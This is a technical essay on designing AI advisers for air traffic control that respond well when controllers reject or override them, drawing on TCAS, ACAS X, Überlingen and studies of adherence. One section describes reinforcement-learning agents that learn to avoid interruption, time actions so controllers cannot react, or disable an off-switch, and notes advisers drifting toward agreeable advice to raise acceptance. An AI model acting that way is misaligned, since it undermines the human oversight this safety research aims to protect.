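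A system can avoid this by recording when each instruction is complete. In Mallard, every planned action has a condition that triggers it and a condition that marks its completion. If an adviser did the same for the controller's clearances, it could hold back new instructions to an aircraft until the previous one was complete or had clearly failed. It would still need a time limit, because a pilot who has misheard a clearance may never complete it.

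With datalink, an old instruction can also arrive after the plan has changed. FlightGlobal reports that clearances waiting in the Iridium satellite network reached aircraft hours late, when they no longer applied, and that some went to the wrong flight. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, warned in *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017) that crews could not see when a controller had sent a message.

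ICAO's *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* (2018), a bulletin for flights over the North Atlantic, describes a remedy that works much like an expiry time. Controllers send each aircraft a maximum delay in seconds when it enters their airspace. If a later message takes longer than that, an Airbus rejects it without showing it to the pilots and notifies the controller. A Boeing displays the message with a warning that it is late. The pilots must then ask the controller by voice what the message was for, and must not act on it until the controller answers.

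The Airbus method is the better model for an adviser because the late instruction disappears and the sender finds out. But some aircraft have a faulty version of the function and others have none, so software on the ground cannot rely on the aircraft to detect an old clearance. If a controller accepts the descent for the head-on pair, sends it by datalink and then decides on the turn, the descent instruction may still be on its way. The system should show that the first message has no reply yet, and the controller should cancel it by voice before giving the new instruction.

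### Asking for a reason

If the controller gave a reason for the rejection, the system would have much less to guess, but asking for one can do more harm than a wrong guess. In the 15 seconds a controller might need to fill in a form, the head-on aircraft come 4 miles closer.

The American Airlines trial suggests that people may avoid forms that ask for their reasons. Users could click "Reject" if a route was unacceptable or "Cancel" if it might be acceptable later. Rejecting a route opened a questionnaire about the reasons, and accepting one also opened a questionnaire, but cancelling did not. Staff evaluated 156 routes, of which they accepted 71, cancelled 67 and rejected 18, so almost four out of five refusals came without a reason. Some of the cancellations were surely genuine cases of "maybe later", but busy staff also had an incentive to click "Cancel" to avoid the questionnaire.

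This mixes up two meanings that the buttons were meant to separate. A system that interpreted every cancellation literally would bring back routes the staff never wanted to see again.

McNally and colleagues had a good argument for asking immediately, since they expected more specific answers than at the end of a shift. Dispatchers can often spare the time, but a tactical controller should be able to refuse with one click, with optional buttons beside it for reasons such as "other aircraft", "later", "next sector" and "unsafe". If the controller ignores these buttons, the system can infer a provisional reason from the next clearance and save the traffic picture. Once the controller has left the position, it can replay the few unclear cases and ask about them, and developers can use the answers to improve the model.

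## Urgent conflicts and the limits of override

After an ordinary rejection, the system adopts the operator's plan and keeps checking it. This is unsafe if the plan leads towards a collision and there is no time for another proposal. The designer has to decide how strongly the system should resist the operator in such cases, given that the system can also be wrong.

### Four responses to an override

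| Response | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Gives way at once | An autopilot disconnects when the pilot presses a button |
| Obey and warn | Gives way but shows the danger | Tower software alerts a controller who clears one aircraft to take off while another has permission to cross the runway |
| Require confirmation | Gives way only after a second, deliberate action | Soft flight envelope protection lets the pilot pass a limit by using more force on the controls |
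| Refuse | Holds its limit whatever the operator does | Hard flight envelope protection stops at the limit however far the pilot moves the controls |

The tower software compares each clearance the controller enters with those already in force. A warning is suitable because an aircraft cleared to cross may already have left the runway. Asking the controller to confirm the clearance would often be pointless, since the pilot may have heard it by radio before the controller enters it. A system can hold back only the instructions it transmits itself.

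Flight envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and structural load. In normal operation, the computers of a modern Airbus stop the bank at 67 degrees. On a Boeing 777, the controls resist a bank beyond 35 degrees, but the pilot can override them by pushing harder. Airbus's hard limits let a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back without stalling, provided the sensors are right. In November 2014, ice blocked two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 that had taken off from Bilbao, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not about to stall. It lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

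A rough test for refusal weighs the two possible mistakes against each other:

(1 − q) × harm of obeying a mistaken override > q × harm of refusing a correct one

Here q is the probability that the operator is right. If both mistakes do equal harm, refusing an override makes sense only when operators are wrong in more than half of such cases, and few developers could show this. A mistaken warning usually does much less harm than a mistaken refusal, so warning is the better choice while the operator still has time to act on it.

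### How TCAS II issues an order

Airborne collision avoidance is the most developed case of software that tells an operator what to do in an emergency. Most airliners carry TCAS II, which works independently of air traffic control. Its urgent orders to climb, descend or level off are collision avoidance advisories, or "resolution advisories" in aviation usage. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

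1. The equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and tracks their distance and altitude.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest point of approach.
3. Typically 20 to 48 seconds before that point, it announces "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet.
4. Typically 15 to 35 seconds before, if both distance and altitude indicate a threat, it compares a climb with a descent. It selects a direction and the mildest order that gives enough vertical distance.
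5. If the other aircraft also has the equipment, the two units coordinate by data link so that their orders are compatible.

For the head-on pair, 35 seconds corresponds to 9.3 miles. A 10-degree turn at that distance would leave only 0.8 miles between the aircraft. TCAS II gives only vertical orders, partly because it measures the direction of other traffic too poorly to calculate turns.

The pilot has five seconds to start responding and must follow the order even if the controller has instructed otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over the order. Once the pilot reports the order, the controller must not try to change the flight path of either aircraft and is no longer responsible for separating them.

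The collision avoidance equipment takes priority over the controller because the controller does not know about an advisory until the pilot reports it, and a controller's instruction can break the coordination between the two aircraft. This rule leads to some unnecessary manoeuvres. In Europe, more than two-thirds of advisories appear while the separation minimum is still intact. Pilots cannot reliably tell at the time which advisories are unnecessary, so the rule does not let them choose which to follow.

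### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 approached each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two positions. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines.

The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS ordered a climb and the Boeing's ordered a descent. The Tupolev's crew had begun to descend and continued after the controller repeated the instruction. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction. The accident, which Matthews (2015) recalls in an article on pilot errors, killed 71 people.

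The Tupolev's crew disregarded the TCAS advisory and followed the controller, who seemed to have the wider view. The rules and manuals of the time were unclear about which took priority, and ICAO later stated explicitly that the advisory does. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. They would have avoided each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev followed the controller's instruction.

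### How often pilots comply

A clear rule has not produced reliable compliance. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data are from the late 2010s, but EUROCONTROL still used them in its 2025 guide.

Their stricter method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one eight seconds after the order. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of orders. However, a pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds and then accelerates as expected needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute. That pilot would fail the test despite doing everything right. A second method allows for reaction time and acceleration, and raises the figure to 55%. Their breakdown by type of order gives these results for the second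 method:

| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend (270 orders) | Level off (759 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction, too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No clear response | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | Under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 5% |

The choice of method most affects the estimate of how often pilots do the opposite of what TCAS orders. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated an early figure of 34%. The second method gives about 1%, because most of the supposed opposite responses came from pilots who levelled off late.

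It does not remove the problem with climb and descend orders, of which pilots correctly followed only about a third. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the orders that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. In an older European study of more than 800 flights, Matthews gives an error rate of 36% for follow-up alarms, though the two studies may have counted errors differently.

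In close encounters with a single climb order, the aircraft were on average 625 feet apart vertically at their closest point when the pilot followed the order and 297 feet apart when the pilot did not respond. The first average comes from only two cases and the second from 17, so they illustrate the danger but are not a reliable measure of it.

The radar study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. EUROCONTROL's main explanations are that pilots misread or misheard the order, gave priority to the controller, or trusted their own judgement of the traffic. The last two count as overrides here, while a misread order is a failure of the display or of training. *TCAS RA Survey*, a SKYbrary article, describes a survey that EUROCONTROL commissioned because earlier estimates of non-compliance ranged from 1% to 35%. The survey received 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries.

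Better data should come from the aircraft, since the radar system updated only every four seconds. IATA planned to add the second method to its flight-data dashboard for airlines in 2025.

### When the pilot does not comply

TCAS II re-evaluates the encounter about every second from the actual motion of both aircraft, without requiring the pilot to accept or reject its order. If the vertical distance is growing too slowly, it can strengthen the order, for example from a normal climb to a faster one. If the other aircraft moves the wrong way, it can reverse the order. After either change, the pilot has only two and a half seconds to start responding.

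At Überlingen, a reversal would have changed the Boeing's instruction from descend to climb when the Tupolev kept descending. The version of TCAS in use did not issue one because its conditions for a reversal did not cover two aircraft descending almost together. Version 7.1, mandatory for large aircraft in Europe since December 2015, detects this situation and can reverse the instruction to the complying crew. Reversals remain rare, and EUROCONTROL counted five in a year of data with 1,242 initial advisories.

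On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also follow the advisory while the pilot monitors it. About a third of the A320 family and A330 fleets had this function enabled in September 2021. For remotely piloted aircraft, planned detect-and-avoid equipment goes further and starts a manoeuvre if the remote pilot does not respond. This is a useful middle course because the default is a safe action, but the remote pilot can still end the manoeuvre.

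Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Their training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, although on average they were in compliance for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, so a brief lapse can be enough to make a response count as less than fully compliant.

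### How ACAS X plans for an uncertain pilot

TCAS II uses rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses what the FAA calls optimised resolution logic. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues began the research behind ACAS X at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the early 2010s.

They treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. In its basic form, it has four parts:

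- **States:** the vertical distance between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally, the order in force, and whether the pilot is responding.
- **Actions:** no order, level off, climb, descend, or a stronger or reversed order.
- **Costs:** a very large cost for a near-collision and small costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an order.
- **Probabilities:** how likely each change of state is in the next second, including the chance that the pilot starts to respond.

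The cost of being in state s is the lowest total that any action a can achieve:

J(s) = min over a [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

The sum covers every state s′ that could follow. Engineers solve the equation by working backwards from the closest point of approach, second by second, and store the results in a table. In flight, the equipment looks up the penalty for each action, allows for uncertainty in its measurements, and selects the action with the lowest penalty.

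The model should include the pilot's response, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course at the same level and only one can manoeuvre. Once its pilot starts a normal climb, that aircraft takes about 5.5 seconds to gain 100 feet, a common vertical limit for a near-collision. Assume that a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of doing so each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds.

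| Order issued before closest approach | Vertical distance if the delay is exactly 5 seconds | Chance of gaining less than 100 feet if the delay varies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 461 feet | 3% |
| 15 seconds | 211 feet | 16% |

The later order appears safe if the delay is fixed, but fails about one time in six if the delay varies realistically around the same average. Waiting one more second, until 14 seconds remain, would raise the failure rate to 19%, but might show that the other aircraft is levelling off and no order is needed. The Markov model balances this extra risk against the disadvantages of an unnecessary order.

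EUROCONTROL reports these results from the European simulations of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft:

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk that remains, compared with no equipment | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Orders in 12 million simulated flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that trigger an order | 97% | 85% |

The first row assumes that pilots follow their orders. When one pilot did not, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa was about 47% greater than that of TCAS II, compared with 16–24% when everyone complied. This is the most relevant result for advice that people may refuse. The response model may not explain all of the advantage, since ACAS Xa also makes more use of the positions that aircraft broadcast.

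ACAS Xa was somewhat less effective than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had the equipment, and it more often gave pilots less than five seconds' warning before an order. In the close encounters without an order, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations found no loss of safety from these encounters. All these figures depend on how well the simulated encounters and pilots match real ones.

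Regulators now allow ACAS Xa but do not generally require it. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made it an alternative to TCAS II that can work with existing equipment. A regulation that the European Union (2025) adopted in February 2025 requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. Airbus's automatic response was not yet available with ACAS Xa in April 2025, so an airline that switched would have lost that function.

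The US House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). The bill would set up a committee to consider requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, according to a House Armed Services Committee summary. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that House and Senate lawmakers agreed in November on key safety reforms, including equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, but were still negotiating the military provisions.

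### EASA's objective HF-07

TCAS reacts to aircraft positions and does not assess the pilot's reasoning. Under EASA's objective HF-07, however, a company should design its system to "detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation", and to alert and assist the user. The system should put the decision in context, find a better option and leave enough time to carry it out.

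EASA notes that a decision can be judged only by the information available to the person who made it and the goals they had to balance. Suppose a controller gives the head-on pair a turn that leaves a safe margin with the wind on the display. If a new wind report then shows that the turn is inadequate but reaches only the software, the controller's decision was still sound. A clearance can also look reckless only because the controller has information that the software lacks.

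The system could identify a poor decision only if it had information about what the operator saw, heard and remembered. A screen log records only what was displayed. EASA suggests recognising hurried decisions from signs such as voice stress, but controllers can make good decisions under stress and overlook aircraft when calm.

The system should judge the predicted outcome and leave the quality of the controller's decision to a later investigation. An alert such as "4 miles in 90 seconds" is useful whether the cause is a mistake, a change in the wind or a missing entry, because the controller can act on it or recognise that the software is missing information. This satisfies the duty to alert and assist without requiring the system to refuse anything. Such an alert should not suggest a fuel-saving route, even though EASA's text also mentions more optimal suggestions.

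### What slower advice can borrow

Like a collision avoidance system, an AI adviser for controllers can check what aircraft actually do, plan for a range of response times and penalize unnecessary alerts. The last safety layer should stay independent of the adviser, because a faulty trajectory used by both the adviser and the conflict alert can make both fail.

The duty to comply with TCAS does not extend to an AI adviser. TCAS has one goal, avoiding collisions, and needs only a few measurements over less than a minute. In EUROCONTROL's data, it issues one advisory about every 7,250 flight hours. An AI adviser may make several proposals an hour and has to balance separation against delay, workload and agreements that may not be in its data. If controllers had to follow its proposals, the software would in effect be controlling the sector.

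Sudden reversals are unsuitable for less urgent advice. A pilot can follow "climb" after "descend" without an explanation because the order concerns only the next few seconds. But a controller who sees a right turn replaced by a left turn may already have arranged other traffic around the right turn. The system should change direction only when the old solution has become unsafe, and should show what changed.

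For the head-on pair, assuming that the level below is free, the response to a refusal should change as the time runs out:

| Time until they meet | Distance | What can still work | Response to the controller's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 to 3:35 | 120 to 57 miles | The 10-degree turn | Accept it and monitor the controller's plan |
| 3:35 to 1:30 | 57 to 24 miles | A sharper turn or a 1,000-foot descent | Accept it, but warn if the current plan fails |
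| 1:30 to 0:35 | 24 to 9 miles | A very sharp turn at first, then only partial separation | Keep the alert on and show one instruction, with no reasons and no confirmation step |
| Under 0:35 | Under 9 miles | The orders from the collision avoidance equipment | Withdraw all proposals and stop sending clearances to either aircraft |

Only the last row includes a refusal, and it applies once a crew has reported an advisory. From that point the controller must not change the flight paths, so blocking a datalink clearance enforces an existing rule. Some countries also send advisories automatically to the controller's screen, but ICAO has published no procedures for using that information. A system that receives an advisory before the crew reports it should stop proposing manoeuvres and alert the controller. It should not block the radio, because the controller may need it to give the crew traffic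 information.

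## Learning from past rejections

The system logs every proposal, the controller's response and what the aircraft then did. Developers can use this log to improve the advice, but it lacks the result they need most, which is how a rejected proposal would have turned out. If the controller of the head-on pair refuses the 1,000-foot descent and turns one aircraft by 10 degrees, developers can see that the turn worked but not whether the descent would have worked better.

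### What the log leaves out

Developers can simulate the refused descent with the recorded winds and traffic, which gives a fair estimate of separation, delay and fuel. But the simulation leaves out the same information that the original proposal did, such as a phone call from the next sector, so a descent that the controller had good reason to refuse can look like a missed opportunity.

Operators may also never learn whether the advice they rejected was right. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person finds out whether a machine was right only after choosing to act, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a perfectly rational person may then never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling some of its advice indefinitely. A controller who always refuses descents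 is in much the same position.

A refusal is also weak evidence that the advice was bad. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. Their overrides helped with products whose sales were growing but did harm with products in decline. In Alibaba's warehouses, some packers chose a smaller box than the software recommended because it didn't account for items that can fold. Others chose a larger box, perhaps to save effort. If a log records only "refused", its readers can't tell whether the operator had better information or chose what was convenient.

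Acceptances can mislead too. If the system proposes the 10-degree turn that the controller was about to give anyway, the acceptance doesn't show that the controller follows advice. An acceptance rate that includes such cases overstates how often the system changes a decision.

Most rejections may come from busy periods because those periods contain more conflicts. In MUFASA, controllers refused about 25% of the advice in busy scenarios and 43% in quiet ones. At those rates, a busy hour with 20 proposals would produce about five rejections, and a quiet hour with four would produce about two. Rejection counts alone would therefore suggest that controllers dislike the advice more when they are busy, although they refuse a smaller share of it.

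### How naive training goes wrong

The simplest way to learn from the log is to label accepted proposals as good and rejected ones as bad, train a model to predict the label, and rank new solutions by the prediction. Suppose controllers like turns and descents equally at any workload, but the system makes 80% of its turn proposals in busy periods and 80% of its descent proposals in quiet ones. At MUFASA's acceptance rates, controllers would accept 71% of the turns and 61% of the descents. The model would learn to rank turns higher, even though the whole difference comes from when the system proposed them.

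Comparing proposals made at similar workload removes the error caused by differences in workload but leaves others. For example, a model trained on the refusals in NASA's Cleveland simulation would give a low rank to solutions that moved an aircraft without datalink, even when moving that aircraft was safest.

The errors can also become permanent, because the model's proposals determine what appears in the next log. Suppose the system stops proposing descents if controllers accept fewer than half of the first five. Even if controllers would accept 60% of descents in the long run, there is a 32% chance that they accept two or fewer of those five. The system would then collect no more evidence about descents and could not correct the error.

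One remedy is to offer the neglected kinds of solution occasionally, in light traffic and only if they pass the separation check. The log should also record how likely the system was to show each proposal, so that developers can give more weight to the kinds it rarely shows.

### Asking controllers for a better solution

A rejection rules out one solution without showing which one the controller wanted. Kent and colleagues propose more informative feedback for Agent Mallard, a planner that works through a ranked list of standard strategies. Controllers would review its solutions to basic training scenarios and either accept the approach or suggest a strategy they prefer. Mallard's plans show how it classified the conflict, which strategy it chose and how it sized each manoeuvre, so a controller can point to the step that went wrong.

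When Mallard separates a head-on pair by moving both aircraft into the lanes on their left, one controller might accept the strategy but want it to start earlier. Developers would then adjust a parameter. Another controller might prefer to move only one aircraft when the next sector is busy, which would require a new strategy and a rule for when to use it. Kent and colleagues want to document the conditions under which controllers prefer an alternative, which would preserve disagreements that an average would hide.

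This is a plan for future work, and controllers would need time for it away from live traffic. Its main attraction is that each lesson changes a readable list that other controllers can check. It may also need fewer examples than training a neural network. MAHALO's attempt to train personal models failed because it had too few examples.

### Choosing advice by the chance that it is followed

Better feedback still leaves the system with advice that controllers often refuse. Most software computes its advice as if the operator will always follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead choose the advice with the best expected result, given the chance that the operator follows it and what the operator will otherwise do. For a single decision, this is

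expected result = p × value if followed + (1 − p) × value of the fallback

where p is the chance of acceptance and the fallback is the operator's own solution.

| Advice | Value if followed | Chance of acceptance | Value of the fallback | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best solution | 100 | 50% | 70 | 85 |
| A more familiar solution | 90 | 90% | 70 | 88 |

The system should therefore offer the familiar solution, although it is worth less than the best one. If controllers accept the best solution more than 60% of the time, the system should offer that instead, so the choice depends on an acceptance rate that developers have to estimate from a biased log.

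The example depends on the two solutions having different chances of acceptance. If controllers followed all advice equally often, the better solution would be the one to propose at any acceptance rate above zero. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's basic model uses a single rate, the adherence level θ. In that model, refusals change the best advice only when one decision affects the next. They treat rates that vary by action as an extension.

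Sequences matter because an operator may follow one step of a plan and drop another. For the head-on pair, two 5-degree turns work as well as one 10-degree turn. But if the controller turns one aircraft and then decides against turning the other, the separation is only 5.2 miles, which is worse than if the controller had followed the whole plan or none of it.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct an example with the same structure. The operator's usual policy earns 0.5 and the algorithm's policy earns 0.55, but an operator who follows the algorithm at each step with probability 0.5 earns only 0.275. The algorithm leads the operator into a situation where following its next recommendation would work well but the operator's usual action works badly. This algorithm's advice beats the usual policy only if the operator follows it more than 95% of the time. They also prove that for any adherence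 level between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which such advice does worse than the usual policy by an arbitrarily large margin.

To find better advice, they change the equation for a Markov decision process, the type of model behind ACAS X, which also allows for a pilot who doesn't respond:

V(s) = max over a [θ × Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) × Q(s, b)]

Here V(s) is the value of situation s, a is the recommended action and b is the operator's usual action. Q is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows. Standard methods solve this equation efficiently. Within the model, the resulting advice never does worse than the operator alone, because the system can always recommend the operator's usual action.

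The benefit of accounting for partial adherence depends on the operator's habits. In a simulated machine-repair problem, ignoring partial adherence reduced the achievable return by up to 13% when the operator's habit was never to repair, but by about 4% when the operator at least repaired broken machines. In a simulated medical problem, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 6.5%. None of the tests involved air traffic, where a trained controller's own choice is usually good.

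Developers will seldom know the adherence level exactly. For the single-rate model, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that planning for the lowest plausible rate gives the best worst case. When rates differ between solutions, this caution can lead to a worse result. If controllers would accept the best solution in the table 70% of the time, offering it would yield 91, but a system that assumed 50% would offer the familiar solution, which yields 88.

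### Keeping unwelcome advice

A system tuned to acceptance can stop offering correct advice that controllers dislike. Under the formula alone, silence never scores higher than advice, because advice worth 100 yields at least 70, the value of silence, however often the controller refuses it. But the system can still drop the advice if another proposal is more likely to be accepted, or if designers subtract a penalty for interrupting. With a penalty of 3 points, it would withhold the best solution once controllers accepted it less than 10% of the time.

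If the system learned to copy a controller's habit of leaving thin margins, the controller would accept more of its proposals. The system would seem from the log to have improved, even though its proposals left less margin.

The chance of acceptance should not affect whether the system warns about a predicted loss of separation. For ordinary proposals, designers can limit how much value the system may give up for a better chance of acceptance. With a limit of 5 points, it would still offer the solution worth 100. The system can also record each time it replaces its best solution with one more likely to be accepted, so that experienced controllers can review a sample.

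A low acceptance rate may also come from bad timing or a poor argument, which developers can fix without changing the advice. If a clearer display raised acceptance of the best solution from 50% to 70%, proposing it would become better than proposing the familiar one. But all of these calculations assume that the system values the solutions correctly, and making the advice more persuasive does harm when it doesn't.

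### Overrides and reinforcement learning

Overrides create a further problem if the system sends some clearances itself and uses reinforcement learning to improve. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to protect the robot from the rain, but the interruptions changed its task.

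A system rewarded for saving flying time could similarly learn to avoid direct routes in sectors where controllers often override them, or to send such routes when controllers have no time to react. Conversely, a system credited for conflicts that controllers took over and solved could learn to provoke takeovers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test for the tendency to avoid interruption, in which a simulated agent can step on a button that disables its off-switch. An agent that is indifferent to interruption should not use the button.

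Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation:

- **Q-learning** adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the *best* next action.
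- **Sarsa** adds it to the discounted value of the next action *actually taken*, including one that a person imposed.

Suppose a direct route earns an immediate reward of 1, the best next action is worth 10, and the action the controller imposes in an override is worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning gives the direct route a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 whether or not the controller overrides. Sarsa gives it a value of 10 without an override and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 with one, which averages 7.3 if the controller overrides half the time. At that override rate, an agent trained with Sarsa would choose an alternative worth 8, while one trained with Q-learning would still choose the direct route.

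Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change so that, after an interruption, it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one. They leave open whether every algorithm is as easy to repair, and are unsure about policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.

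Deleting the overridden cases from the data would probably introduce another bias. Only the direct routes that controllers did not override would remain, so direct routes would look better than they are.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa need strong assumptions. The number of situations must be finite, and the agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. It must also keep trying every action in every situation. The most awkward assumption for aviation is that the agent must sometimes ignore an interruption while learning, so that it can explore. The chance that it obeys rises towards 100%, but under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it could still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real aircraft.

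Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the rewards correctly. In air traffic, an override is often a sign that the rewards are wrong, for instance because they omit an agreement with the next sector. A system that does not learn from overrides would keep making the same mistake. Developers therefore need to examine the overrides separately and correct the rewards or the missing data themselves.

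### Frozen and adaptive models

Much of this difficulty arises because the agent learns while people are interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong note that developers can let an algorithm finish learning and interrupt it only afterwards. Similarly, an air traffic adviser can learn continuously in service, or developers can retrain it periodically and freeze each version until the next release.

| | Learns during operations | Frozen between releases |
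|---|---|---|
| New routes or procedures | Can adapt within days | Adapts at the next release |
| The same conflict a week later | The advice may have changed | The advice stays the same |
| Tests before use | Cover an earlier state of the model | Cover the version in use |
| A run of misleading rejections | Can affect live advice immediately | Developers can find it before release |
| Investigation of an incident | Needs a copy of the model from that moment | Needs only the version number |

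Current European guidance, EASA's Issue 2, covers only models that are trained offline and fixed at the time of approval. It excludes reinforcement learning and learning in operation. This exclusion is not a legal ban, but a company whose model kept learning in service would have no set of objectives to follow. The proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, but EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation.

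Freezing the model fixes how it responds to a given set of inputs, but still allows some adjustment. A controller can change the preferred separation margin, because that is an input to the model. The system can also withhold a refused proposal for the rest of a conflict, because that follows a fixed rule.

Retraining needs its own controls. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and lists configuration control, which keeps track of versions and changes, as part of the evidence for a safe system. A cautious release cycle could work like this:

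1. Separate real refusals from expired, modified and cancelled proposals, and group them by workload.
2. Have controllers review a sample, including refusals that the simulation suggests were mistakes.
3. Train a new version offline.
4. Test it on a fixed set of conflicts, some of which have a correct solution that controllers tend to dislike.
5. Run it alongside the old version on live traffic without showing its advice, and examine where the two differ.
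6. Release it with a description of the changes, and keep the old version ready in case of problems.

The fourth step matters most for learning from rejections, because a model that has only become more agreeable would do well on the log but badly on those conflicts. Freezing the model would not be enough to catch this, because a model retrained every six months on responses to its own advice can still narrow its proposals, though more slowly than a continuous learner.

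Between releases, developers also have to watch for changes in how controllers respond. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that adherence may rise or fall as people gain experience with a system. If a version is built on an assumed 50% acceptance rate for a certain kind of solution and controllers accept only 40% of 200 such proposals, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Before retraining the system, developers should find out whether the traffic, the controllers' trust or the quality of the advice has changed, since only some of these causes call for different advice.

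## Measuring joint performance in simulators and in live use

A new version of a system is an improvement only if the operator and software do better together. Developers and agencies often report the acceptance rate, which is easy to measure but can rise while results get worse.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. Accepting a good proposal saves one minute compared with the operator's own solution, and accepting a bad one adds 20 minutes. Rejecting a proposal neither saves nor adds time.

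| | Acceptance rate | Good proposals accepted, out of 90 | Bad proposals accepted, out of 10 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager team | 93% | 85 | 8 | 75 minutes lost |
| Selective team | 76% | 75 | 1 | 55 minutes gained |
| Software alone (every proposal accepted) | 100% | 90 | 10 | 110 minutes lost |
| Operators alone (no proposals) | – | – | – | 0 |

The eager team would have done better without the tool, but neither the number of proposals it accepts nor the number of correct decisions it makes shows this. It accepts more proposals than the selective team and makes 87 correct decisions, accepting 85 good proposals and rejecting two bad ones, while the selective team makes 84.

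Two other measures explain the result. Over-reliance means accepting proposals that are worse than the operator's own solution, and under-reliance means rejecting proposals that are better. As shares of the bad and good proposals, they work out like this:

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Eager team | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |
| Selective team | 1 of 10 (10%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |

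In this example, the net result in minutes is

90 × (1 − under-reliance) − 200 × over-reliance

The selective team gives up 15 minutes by refusing good advice but avoids most of the damage from bad advice. If accepting a bad proposal lost a team less than about 1.4 minutes, the eager team would do better. A traffic manager who can correct a poor reroute an hour later can therefore accept proposals more readily than a tactical controller.

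The last two rows of the first table matter because a team can outperform the software and still do worse than people working without it, as the eager team does. A study of joint performance therefore needs a condition in which people work without the tool. An acceptance rate, such as the 46% for NASA's auto resolver, or an agreement score, such as MAHALO's, cannot replace that comparison.

Over-reliance is also hard to measure when bad proposals are rare. If a team rejects all 60 bad proposals it receives, the true rate at which it accepts bad proposals is probably below 5%. Collecting 60 bad proposals takes about 600 proposals when one in ten is bad, and 6,000 when one in a hundred is. Researchers can collect them faster in a simulator by planting bad proposals, though people who meet many of them become more suspicious than they would be at work.

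### A test for undegraded performance after a rejection

A rejected proposal can still worsen performance, though the table assumes it does not. The operator spends time reading the proposal, may start to doubt a sound plan, and may neglect other aircraft meanwhile. One test is that results after a rejection should be no worse than those of the same operator without the tool.

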